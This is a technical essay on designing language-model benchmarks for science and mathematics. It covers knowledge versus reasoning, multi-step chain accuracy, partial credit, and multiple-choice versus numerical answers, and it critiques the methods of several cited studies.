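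A further experiment makes it doubtful that these results prove the small models lacked knowledge. The researchers trained a version of Qwen on written solutions to mathematics problems, with no science in them, and extracted facts from its working on science questions. The original Qwen scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from its own working and 63.7% when given facts from the mathematics version. Yet when the researchers asked the original Qwen about these facts directly, it got 82% right, about the same as the mathematics version. It could recall most of them when asked, but had failed to use them in its working on the science questions.

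The gain from supplying facts therefore combines the effects of giving the model facts it lacks, reminding it of facts it knows but doesn't retrieve, and possibly hinting at the method.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards. Newer models still benefit from help in some tests, as the previous section showed for Grok 4 Fast, but the strongest may benefit little. Web access, for example, raised GPT-6 Astra's score on *TheoPhysEval* only slightly. Search is a cruder aid than a list of relevant facts, so this result gives only a rough idea of how much knowledge such a model lacks.

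### Matched pairs

Abdaljalil and colleagues avoid hints in the prompt by comparing two complete problems. They call a pair of problems isomorphic if it meets four conditions:

- The problems come from different sciences.
- They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting numbers.
- Each piece of knowledge in one corresponds to one piece in the other, and swapping them turns one solution into the other.
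- The two problems share no knowledge.

The gas problem from the previous section is one half of such a pair. The solver recalls PV = nRT and substitutes the given values. The other half asks for the pH of a weak acid with a concentration C of 0.10 moles per litre and a dissociation constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver recalls pH = −log √(KₐC), substitutes the values and gets 2.87. The argument is that a model that can solve the gas problem but not the acid problem must lack the chemistry knowledge, because it has shown that it can carry out the procedure.

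The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partners for existing problems and three models check them. They ended up with 144 pairs covering physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. They then compared a reasoning model with a standard one, or the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. A *gain* is a problem that the reasoning version gets right and the standard version gets wrong. For each comparison, they counted the pairs with a gain only on the original problem (k_s), only on the partner (k_t) and on both (k_b), and calculated:

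p_know = (k_s + k_t) / (k_s + k_t + k_b)

If reasoning mode makes a model better at a procedure, it should help with both problems in a pair, and p_know should be low. If it helps the model remember a particular fact, it should help with only one of the two problems.

| Reasoning version / standard version | Original only | Partner only | Both | p_know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 100% |
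| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on / off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on / off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 78% |
| All five | 41 | 22 | 6 | 91% |

In 63 of the 69 pairs with any gain, the gain was on one side only. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that 91% of the gains depend on knowledge, and that reasoning mode mainly helps models retrieve facts on short science problems.

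The conclusion doesn't follow, because gains that fall at random also land mostly on one side. Suppose that each problem has a small probability g of showing a gain, independently of its partner. A pair then has exactly one gain with probability 2g(1 − g) and two with probability g². Putting these into the formula gives:

p_know = 2g(1 − g) / (2g(1 − g) + g²) = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g)

With g = 0.05, p_know is 97%, although knowledge plays no part in the calculation. The actual rate of gains was close to 0.05, with 75 gains in 1,440 problem results (5.2%) across the five comparisons. At that rate, chance alone would give about two pairs with gains on both sides, but the researchers found six. The excess is weak evidence for the explanation they reject, and it is weaker still because four of the six pairs came from one comparison.

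Many of the gains also appear to have been noise. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems but lost 20 that it had solved with the mode off. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. The researchers ran each model once per problem, so an item that a model gets right about half the time could easily count as a gain. Lucky guesses make this more likely, because 71.5% of the pairs are four-option multiple choice. If both versions of a model guess on such a question, only the reasoning version will be right 19% of the time. Around 30% of Qwen3-32B's replies in each mode were also invalid, for example empty or cut off. Excluding these replies leaves p_know high, at 87.5%, but doesn't remove the effect of chance.

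The comparison between modes is also weaker than its name suggests, because all the models were told to think step by step and so the standard versions wrote out their working too. The experiment compares more reasoning with less, and problems of three to five steps may not need the extra reasoning.

Some pairs are poorly matched. In one published example, the physics problem gives the speed of a liquid where a pipe is 2 cm wide and asks for its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. The solver has to square the diameters to compare the areas, whereas the chemistry problem gives the areas directly and so needs one fewer step. Another pair asks for the probability that an average falls in a given range, first for people's oxygen intake and then for the concentration of a salt solution. Both halves need the same theorem from statistics, although a pair is supposed to share no knowledge. The reference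 answer for the second half is also wrong, because it repeats 0.6247 from the first half when the numbers in the question give 0.878. A model that solves both correctly can therefore show a gain on only one, which raises p_know.

Matched pairs could still work with a better analysis. Researchers would need to run each model many times on every problem, subtract losses from gains, and compare the number of gains on both sides with the number that chance predicts. They would also need newer models, because the ones in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025.

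### Changed rules

Researchers can also give the model a *counterfactual* task, which changes a rule it remembers. If a question states that the symbol + now means multiplication, a model that adds anyway gives a predictable wrong answer, so the mistake shows that it used the remembered rule.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes single arithmetic steps from GSM8K and changes the rules in nine ways. For example, the answer to 123 + 10 is 1,230 if + means multiplication, 138 if 5 is added to every result, and 205 if results are written in base 8. A program picks the problems and the details of each rule when the test is run, then works out the answers, so new questions are always available. The test has two versions, one in which the prompt explains the rule and one in which the model has to infer it from solved examples.

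Some of the new answers are the same as in ordinary arithmetic. If the digits 1 and 2 are swapped in both the question and the result, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, which swaps back to 133, the ordinary answer. A model that uses only ordinary arithmetic therefore scores about 20%, which is what GPT-5 scored when it was given neither a rule nor any examples.

| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
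| 8 examples, no rule | 73.3% |
| 512 examples, no rule | 87.2% |
| The rule, no examples | 83.7% |
| The rule and 512 examples | 96.4% |

GPT-5 could therefore ignore ordinary arithmetic in almost every case when given enough information. Weaker models did this less reliably. GPT-4o-mini scored 71% with the rule and no examples, but only 47% with 512 examples and no rule. With few examples, Qwen2.5-72B often used ordinary arithmetic instead. With more examples, it did so less often but made more mistakes applying the new rule.

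The version that states the rule is better for separating recall from application, because inferring a hidden rule is a separate skill and, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, more than one rule may fit the examples. But even a stated rule can make the task harder as well as making memory less useful. A model that has to reverse the digits of two numbers, add them and reverse the result has more chances to make a mistake than one that simply adds. The researchers set no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from relying on memory and how much from the extra steps. Training on other rules also seems to help less than one might expect. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight of the rules, it usually got no better at the ninth, and on one rule its score fell by 25 points. The main exception was the rule that reverses the sign of the answer.

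*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises material that a model could recall while keeping the rules of each problem intact. It starts with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem shows words or sentences in a language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate something new. A student who has never seen Turkish can do this from the examples, but a model that can already translate Turkish doesn't need to work out the grammar.

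To prevent this, the researchers replace the letters of the language according to a scheme written for each problem. The scheme has to preserve the patterns that the solver needs to find, so it can't be random. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, and -suz after o or u, because the vowels in each pair sound alike in certain ways. The scheme may swap one pair for another, but splitting a pair would hide the pattern. With up to six disguised versions of every problem, the benchmark has 6,995 questions and answers.

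The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while the top score on the disguised ones was 48%, by GPT-5. When each problem was scored by GPT-5's worst result on any version of it, the model got 29%, so its success depended heavily on which letters the problem used.

Part of the 11-point drop comes from the strange spellings, which are harder for anyone to work with, rather than from lost knowledge of the languages. Khouja and colleagues measured this effect by giving six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom got either an original or a disguised version. People did 5.7 points worse on the disguised versions. Reasoning models did worse by almost the same amount on these problems, 5.8 points, while the average for all the models fell by 8.6 points. There is no such comparison for the hard problems.

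Other results do point to knowledge of the languages. The drop was largest for widely spoken languages, reaching an average of 59 points across models on the Japanese and Finnish problems. At the two hardest levels, it grew with the number of speakers. If strange spelling alone caused the drop, it should be about the same size however many people speak the language. The researchers also tested some models on five problems from the 2025 competition before the problems appeared online, and found a similar drop. The models could not have memorised those problems, so their advantage on the original versions probably came from knowing the language.

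Another possible cause is that models read text in chunks, usually common groups of letters, and a disguised word may break into unhelpful ones. When the researchers made one model read the text letter by letter, its scores didn't improve. But that model got under 9% even on the original problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger ones. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are from 2025, so the scores can't show how much current models still depend on knowing the language.

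The study measured recall most directly by removing the examples a solver needs. Reasoning alone cannot then produce the answer, so any points must come from knowledge or guessing. GPT-4o still scored 8% on the original problems, in some cases by translating straight into Welsh, and 2% on the disguised ones. A designer can run the same check on almost any calculation by removing a necessary value. For example, nobody can work out the speed change in the probe problem without the planet's gravitational parameter, so a model that still answered 2.448 km/s would almost certainly have seen the answer before.

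## Problems that take several steps

The probe's total speed change of 2.448 km/s is the result of the last of seven calculations. A model that has memorised one of them still has to do the other six. The final number depends on all seven, so a program can check the whole chain by checking that number. A chain's answer is also hard to guess, and a chain can separate models that have nearly the same accuracy on single steps.

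A drawback of multi-step problems is that a wrong answer reveals little about its cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from knowing how to do each kind of step and from execution (carrying out the plan). A model can get the probe problem wrong by not thinking of an ellipse, by misremembering the speed formula or by subtracting wrongly.

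### What counts as a step

A *step* is one calculation or inference, and an *intermediate result* is a value that one step produces and a later one uses. The transfer breaks down like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result (km/s) | Uses steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed on the inner circle | 5.590 | – |
| 2 | Speed at the near end of the ellipse | 7.024 | – |
| 3 | Speed at the far end of the ellipse | 1.873 | – |
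| 4 | Speed on the outer circle | 2.887 | – |
| 5 | First burn | 1.434 | 1, 2 |
| 6 | Second burn | 1.014 | 3, 4 |
| 7 | Total | 2.448 | 5, 6 |

The four speeds don't depend on each other, so the longest chain of dependent steps has only three: a speed, a burn and the total.

The number of steps also depends on what counts as a step, so counts from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Finding half the long axis of the ellipse, 19,000 km, could count as an eighth step. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2025), a set of 1,200 physics problems, requires every step to apply a physics theorem. On a strict reading of that rule, the transfer has only four steps, because adding and subtracting apply no theorem. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason for longer, gets a definite count by linking separate short problems. It contrasts these linked problems with competition problems, which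 also need many dependent steps but come without a count.

### A simple model of chain accuracy

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and the answer is right only if every step is. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, a third step multiplies this by p again, and so on. For n steps:

accuracy = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.95, it solves about 70% of seven-step problems (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). With p = 0.99, it solves about 93%. The 4-point difference on single steps grows to 23 points over seven steps and to more than 50 points over 50 steps (8% against 61%).

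*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same result in terms of the error rate ε = 1 − p and gives an upper limit that is easy to estimate, (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the length at which a model's success rate falls to some level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors at each step are independent, a model with 95% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 14 steps correctly. At the same success rate, the chain length rises to about 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and 693 with 99.9%. Long chains can therefore still rank models whose scores on single-step tests are all close to 100%.

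### Where the simple model fails

Reasoning models check their work. If a model corrects half its mistakes, its effective step accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it solves 84% of seven-step problems instead of 70%. The share of mistakes that models correct varies. On a 200-problem subset of PhysReason, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 its earlier working and prompted it to try again. Its score fell from 56.6% to 52.3%. When the prompt also located and explained its first mistake, the score rose, but only to 58.3%.

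Steps also differ in difficulty. Six steps at 99.9% and one at 70% give an overall accuracy of 70%, the same as seven steps at 95%. But adding seven more 99.9% steps to the first chain only lowers its accuracy to 69%, while adding seven more 95% steps to the second lowers it to 49%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that real model output is more like the first case. It estimates that only 5% to 10% of the word fragments a model writes depend on distant context, so a few decisions determine reliability.

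Mistakes also tend to cluster. A model may get every step of one problem right, then get many steps of another wrong because it misread the question. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of the items and gets each step right half the time on the rest. Its average step accuracy is still 95%, but it solves about 90% of seven-step problems because all its mistakes fall on the remaining 10%.

One mistake can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. Every message then named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first addition almost perfectly, but by the 15th message even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that some of the earlier totals were wrong. The more wrong totals it contained,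 the less accurate the models were at the 100th message, even when judged only on the latest addition. Wrong totals did not have this effect on Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on.

Accuracy sometimes falls abruptly as steps are added. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with one to 12 dependent steps. GPT-4o mini solved every problem with up to four steps and none with five or more, and all seven models scored zero at 12 steps. The paper attributes the failures to compounding errors, using a 5% error rate per step as an illustration, but at that rate a model would still solve 54% of the 12-step problems. GPT-4o mini's fall from 100% to 0% with one added step suggests that it hit some definite limit.

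### Long chains that need little reasoning

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the pⁿ formula, GPT-5 was right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini on 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step produced an 18-fold difference in length. This makes the task a sensitive test of reliability, but it doesn't test hard reasoning, because the researchers deliberately supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan, and the numbers can be added in any order.

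Logic puzzles can also be long but easy. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 models with downloadable weights on rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random labels in place of the letters. The model had to decide whether the last statement was true, given that the first one was. Most models remained nearly perfect up to 128 rules. Only one rule applies at each step, so the solver never has to choose between rules.

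In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim got the opposite result with far fewer steps. Their hardest problems are 22 deductions deep, in prompts of 62,000 tokens. As the depth grew, none of the eight reasoning models tested did better than chance. A prompt of that size holds much more than 22 short rules, so a large part of the difficulty is probably finding the relevant material.

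### Short cuts

Another weakness of the 128-rule result is that the correct answer to every puzzle is "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always replied "True" would get full marks. Islam and colleagues also tried puzzles in which one premise contradicts the chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without reasoning training then scored close to zero, as they would if they always answered "True". However, the prompt didn't tell them to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions, so they may have understood the label differently. Breaking a link in half the chains, so that the last statement no longer follows, would remove the shortcut.

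Researchers met the same problem earlier in reading tests. HotpotQA, from 2018, is a set of questions meant to require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The solver is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so the solver can answer from that paragraph without reading about the reserve.

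Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and so couldn't combine them. It scored 67 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answer, while the best systems of the time scored about 70. People did nearly as well without one of the two necessary paragraphs (82) as with all ten (87). The researchers also examined 100 questions of the two-paragraph type and found that only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the other paragraphs offered no plausible alternative answer. Another 26 contained more clues than the solver needed, eight were one-step questions, and four had faulty answers.

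Choosing more misleading paragraphs lowered the model's score to 47, but retraining on such paragraphs brought it back up to 60. *MuSiQue* (2021) therefore joined single-step questions so that the answer to one was part of the next, and selected combinations that couldn't be answered without connecting the steps.

### Linking known problems

Benchmark designers now use the same method in mathematics. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joins pairs of GSM8K problems to make a set called compositional GSM. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns are in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of 27 unicorns are there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, is then used in the second problem as the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Timothy's locker is eight times as large, and the final answer is its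 size, 48 cubic inches.

If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and a share S₂ of the second problems separately, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Most models did worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored above 80% on competition problems from MATH but below 60% on these pairs of primary-school maths problems. Models did about as well on the second problems with changed numbers as on the originals, so memorised answers were not the main cause. Some models missed details in the first problem because a second one followed it. Many got the first right but the second wrong, although they could solve the second on its own.

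*R-Horizon* (2025) extended this to up to 16 problems and counted a chain as solved only if every answer was right. The table compares its results with pⁿ, using the score on single problems as p. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and R1-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model and source of problems | One problem | Problems linked | pⁿ | Actual |
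|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

The formula works well in the first row and badly in the others, even for the same model with nearly the same starting score. Most of the extra failures were ordinary mistakes within individual problems, and few were errors in the arithmetic linking the problems. Models also stopped after answering only some of the problems, spent too much of their working on the early ones, and rarely went back to check an earlier problem.

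Training on linked problems removed much of the shortfall. R1-Qwen-7B solved 8.4% of the eight-problem chains after training on single problems and 50.6% after training on chains of four, although its score on single problems was about 95% in both cases. A low score on linked problems may therefore mean that a model isn't used to the format rather than that its mathematics is weak.

R-Horizon's way of linking problems also lets a model answer the second problem from memory. Suppose the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 30. A program replaces the 30 with a variable defined as the first answer plus 18. The variable still equals 30, so the second problem keeps its original answer, and a model that recognises the problem can give that answer without using the 12. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this by choosing links that change the second answer.

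In *LongCoT*, experts design the chains instead of joining existing problems. Its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic have short questions and checkable answers, but solving one can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each step is manageable on its own, so failures should come from planning badly or losing track of the whole problem.

### CFE-Bench

Problems built by combining simpler ones have artificial links between their steps. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes multi-step problems from real university courses. Its benchmark, CFE-Bench, has 449 problems in more than 20 subjects, mostly physics, mathematics and engineering, and 144 of them require an image. Instructors had used the problems repeatedly in homework and exams and published them with solutions, so errors are more likely to have been noticed than in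 newly written questions. Seventeen specialists also spent 945 hours reviewing them. In February 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7%, with reasoning models limited to 16,000 tokens of thinking.

The researchers divided every reference solution into units to find out where models go wrong. Each unit is a sub-question whose answer a grader can check, such as a formula or a number. A language model proposed the units under two rules. A sub-question must not contain its own answer, and the solver must be able to answer it from the original problem and the earlier units. People then checked the proposed units.

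One example has 11 units. A wire joins two metal plates, and between the plates is a slab of slightly conducting material with electric charge spread evenly through it. The task is to find the current through the wire. The steps in the reference solution are to write down a formula for the current, find the electric field at one plate, work out how the charge decays, and substitute until two terms cancel, giving a current of zero.

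A solver can find the answer much faster, without working out how the charge decays. The total current, which includes the effect of the changing field, is the same at every depth in the slab, so it equals its average across the slab. That average depends only on the voltage between the plates, which the wire keeps at zero, so the current must be zero. Zero is also an obvious guess. The 11 units describe only one solution, so they are a poor measure of how much reasoning the problem requires.

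The researchers then took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and gave it various kinds of help, with eight attempts each time.

| What the model received | What it had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier units with their answers | The next sub-question | About 80% to 90% right |
| The first several sub-questions, without answers | The whole problem | Less improvement than with answers |
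| The same sub-questions, with answers | The whole problem | The most improvement, especially in the middle of the chain |
| One sub-question, without its answer | The whole problem | Accuracy stayed low |
| One sub-question, with its answer | The whole problem | Nearly as good as a long list of sub-questions without answers |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model can usually do the individual steps but mainly struggles to derive correct intermediate results and keep them correct over a long solution. The comparison of help with and without answers supports part of this, since telling the model what to work out next was of limited use, while giving it a single correct value helped a lot. Help near the end of a chain is weaker evidence, because the answer to a late unit may almost be the final answer.

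But 80% to 90% accuracy per step is low for long problems. The reference solutions to the text problems that the model failed have 11 units on average, and pⁿ predicts a success rate of only 9% to 31% at that length. Ordinary mistakes on single steps could therefore explain most of the failures, without any separate weakness in connecting steps. This also explains why giving the model one intermediate result helps so much. At 85% per step, a model completes 11 steps 17% of the time. If it receives the sixth result and needs nothing earlier, it has five steps left and succeeds 44% of the time.

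The number of units hardly predicted which text problems the model would fail. The instructors' solutions averaged 10.9 units for the failed problems and about 10.6 for the solved ones. The difference was larger for problems with pictures, at about 12.4 units against 11.0. The model's solutions were longer than the instructors', by 14% on the text problems (12.2 units against 10.7) and 18% on those with pictures (13.9 against 11.7). Gao and colleagues regard the extra units as inefficient and as extra chances to make a mistake, though some may be useful checks.

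### Grading the whole chain or giving partial credit

Grading only the final answer gives every wrong answer a zero. On the probe problem, a model that gets both burns right but adds them wrongly scores the same as one that repeats the textbook figure for an Earth orbit. Partial credit can separate them. With equal credit for each of the seven steps, the model that made only the addition error would get 86%.

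PhysReason provides both kinds of score. Its problems come in four groups, from knowledge questions that take 3.3 steps on average to hard ones that take 15.6. For the step score, a language model finds the part of the reply that matches each step of the reference solution, then gives half the credit for the formula and half for the value. The answer score ignores the working but gives partial credit when a problem has several sub-questions. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results next to those of the simple model with p = 0.925. The simple model's step score treats every step after the first mistake as wrong.

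| Group | Average steps | Answer score | Simple model | Step score | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.3 | 75.1% | 77% | 85.9% | 85% |
| Easy | 5.0 | 65.1% | 68% | 79.8% | 80% |
| Medium | 8.4 | 54.8% | 52% | 72.0% | 71% |
| Hard | 15.6 | 32.0% | 30% | 51.5% | 56% |

One value for step accuracy reproduces all eight scores to within 5 points, so the hard problems may be hard for this model mainly because they are long. The fit could be partly luck, since the groups also differ in the theorems they need and a real grader can give credit for a correct formula after a mistake. It also doesn't hold for GPT-4o, whose answer scores would require a step accuracy of about 81% on the knowledge questions and 87% on the hard ones.

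Partial credit can reward a model for writing down standard formulas at the start of problems it never finishes. It can also change which model ranks higher. In PhysReason, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly higher answer score than QvQ-72B, a reasoning model from Alibaba (34.7% against 32.7%), but a much lower step score (49.9% against 57.7%). Someone who needs correct answers would need the answer scores to see that Claude is the better choice.

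Step grading also depends on finding mistakes reliably. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the first mistake in a solution, the models were right 33% to 38% of the time. Comparing the solution step by step with a reference solution raised accuracy to at least 97%. That method needs a detailed reference solution for every problem, and it works only if the solver uses a similar approach. A student who used the quick argument about the current between the plates would get the right answer but match hardly any of the 11 units.

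## Fixed numerical answers compared with multiple choice

Multiple-choice answers are easier to mark than numerical ones because they need no tolerance and no rule for reading units, which is why MMLU, GPQA and many other benchmarks use them. But the options include the correct answer, which a model may recognise without being able to work it out. Many designers of science and mathematics benchmarks therefore leave out the options and ask for a single number. A program can still mark the reply, as long as only one number is correct.

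### What guessing adds to a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With c options per item, one guess in c is right, so on average:

observed score = k + (1 − k)/c

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 70% on average with four options and 64% with ten. Guessing also narrows the gap between models. With four options, a model that knows 80% of the answers scores 85% on average, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point difference in score. Guessing adds noise as well, because on 100 four-option items the weaker model guesses 40 times, and the number it guesses correctly has a standard deviation of 2.7.

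Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate k from the score:

k = (observed score − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

This corrects only for blind guessing. If a model with k = 0.6 can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it scores 80%, and the correction lowers this only to 73%.

In calculations, the options also help a model recover from mistakes. If the probe item offered the options 1.593, 2.448, 2.703 and 3.854 km/s, a model that made a slip and got 2.5 would probably choose 2.448 because it is the closest, and would earn the point.

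### Options without the question

Some models can do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model beat the score from always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this.

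Multiple-choice options can give away the answer. One cause, as shash42 points out, is that question writers often make up the wrong options, so the right one can stand out. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then testing it on items left out of training.

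| Benchmark | Options | Blind guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, yet the trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to spot. Going from four options to ten may therefore reduce successful guessing by much less than the formula predicts.

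The table shows that the options contain clues, but not that models use them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 questions to catch models that rely on such clues. They tested 12 models that could also see the question and found no sign that they did. shash42 argues, however, that once people start training models to score well on a benchmark, the models will eventually find its shortcuts.

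A model that picks the correct option without seeing the question may still be reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that reasoning models sometimes infer the missing question and then answer it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested this directly by asking 12 models to reconstruct medical exam questions from their options. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 27% of them, and the weakest 9%. The models may have remembered some of these questions and inferred others, but in either case the options contained a lot of information about the question.

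### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also removed the options from 2,576 of the exam questions and had another language model grade the free answers. The average score of the 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options should score about 63%, so blind guessing accounts for only about 12 points of the 31-point drop.

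Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions. In many multiple-choice questions, only the options show what kind of answer is expected. Chandak and colleagues had people check whether questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond were specific enough without options and had a single correct answer. More than half of the questions did not meet both criteria. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models on every question, so some models may have lost points for reasonable answers that differed from the reference answer.

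Even on the questions that passed the check, models did much worse without options, and scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%. Chandak and colleagues graded these free answers by *answer matching*, in which an LLM judge decides whether a reply means the same as the reference answer. To test the method, people graded 800 replies by hand, and the best LLM judges agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results were a poor guide to whether a model could produce the answer itself. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they had an agreement of 0.26 with the correctness of free answers to hard MATH problems, while a small LLM judge had 0.97. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

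Calculation questions allow a cleaner comparison because removing the options rarely changes what the question means. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 670 atmospheric science items from an existing benchmark. Models either chose from four options or wrote a program to calculate the answer, and three models did both.

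| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Calculated, within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning on | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

When three more models were included, using multiple-choice scores from the original benchmark, the corrected gap was 20 to 39 points. It shrank to 12 to 27 points when the researchers removed items with suspect reference answers. Wrong reference answers do more harm when a model has to calculate its answer than when it chooses from a list, because with a list it can still pick the closest option. In some replies, the model got a badly wrong value, remarked that it wasn't among the options and chose the nearest one. Having to write a program probably explains little of the gap for strong models, which did about as well with code as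 without it on the researchers' own problems.

Removing the options can also change how models rank. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and trailed it by 7 without them. Chandak and colleagues also saw several models change places. But in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the order of the six models stayed the same without options, even though scores on questions about the news fell from 87% to about 71%.

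Multiple choice can also hide damage to a model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined models after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. On a scale where 1 means losing all the accuracy that could be lost, the loss was 0.21 on free answers but only 0.05 on multiple choice.

### Replacing the correct option

Another approach keeps the multiple-choice format but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. A model can then no longer recognise a familiar answer and has to reject each of the other options. When Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested this on 16 models in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% of its original value.

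Their earlier preprint, *None of the Others* (2025), reports the scores for each model. On the English version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models have learned from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is rarely correct.

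That habit makes the size of the fall hard to interpret, because a model may have the knowledge and still avoid the phrase. Rejecting three options can also require more knowledge than recognising one. Memorised test questions can't be the main cause, since accuracy fell by an average of 50% on a private set of university entrance questions, not much less than the 57% on MMLU. Models trained to reason generally lost less accuracy. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

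A model that calculates 2.448 km/s and doesn't see it in the list can choose "none of the others", so the new option should cause little trouble in calculation questions. But the models that picked the nearest value in Ran and colleagues' experiment would get such an item wrong.

### Conditions for a single correct number

A question without answer options has to be worded so that only one answer is correct. The probe item does this with a few short phrases, and removing any one of them makes another answer also correct.

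| What the item must fix | Wording in the probe item | Possible answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | "in km/s" | 2,448, in metres per second |
| Constants | The planet's gravitational parameter | 3.091, using the Earth's value |
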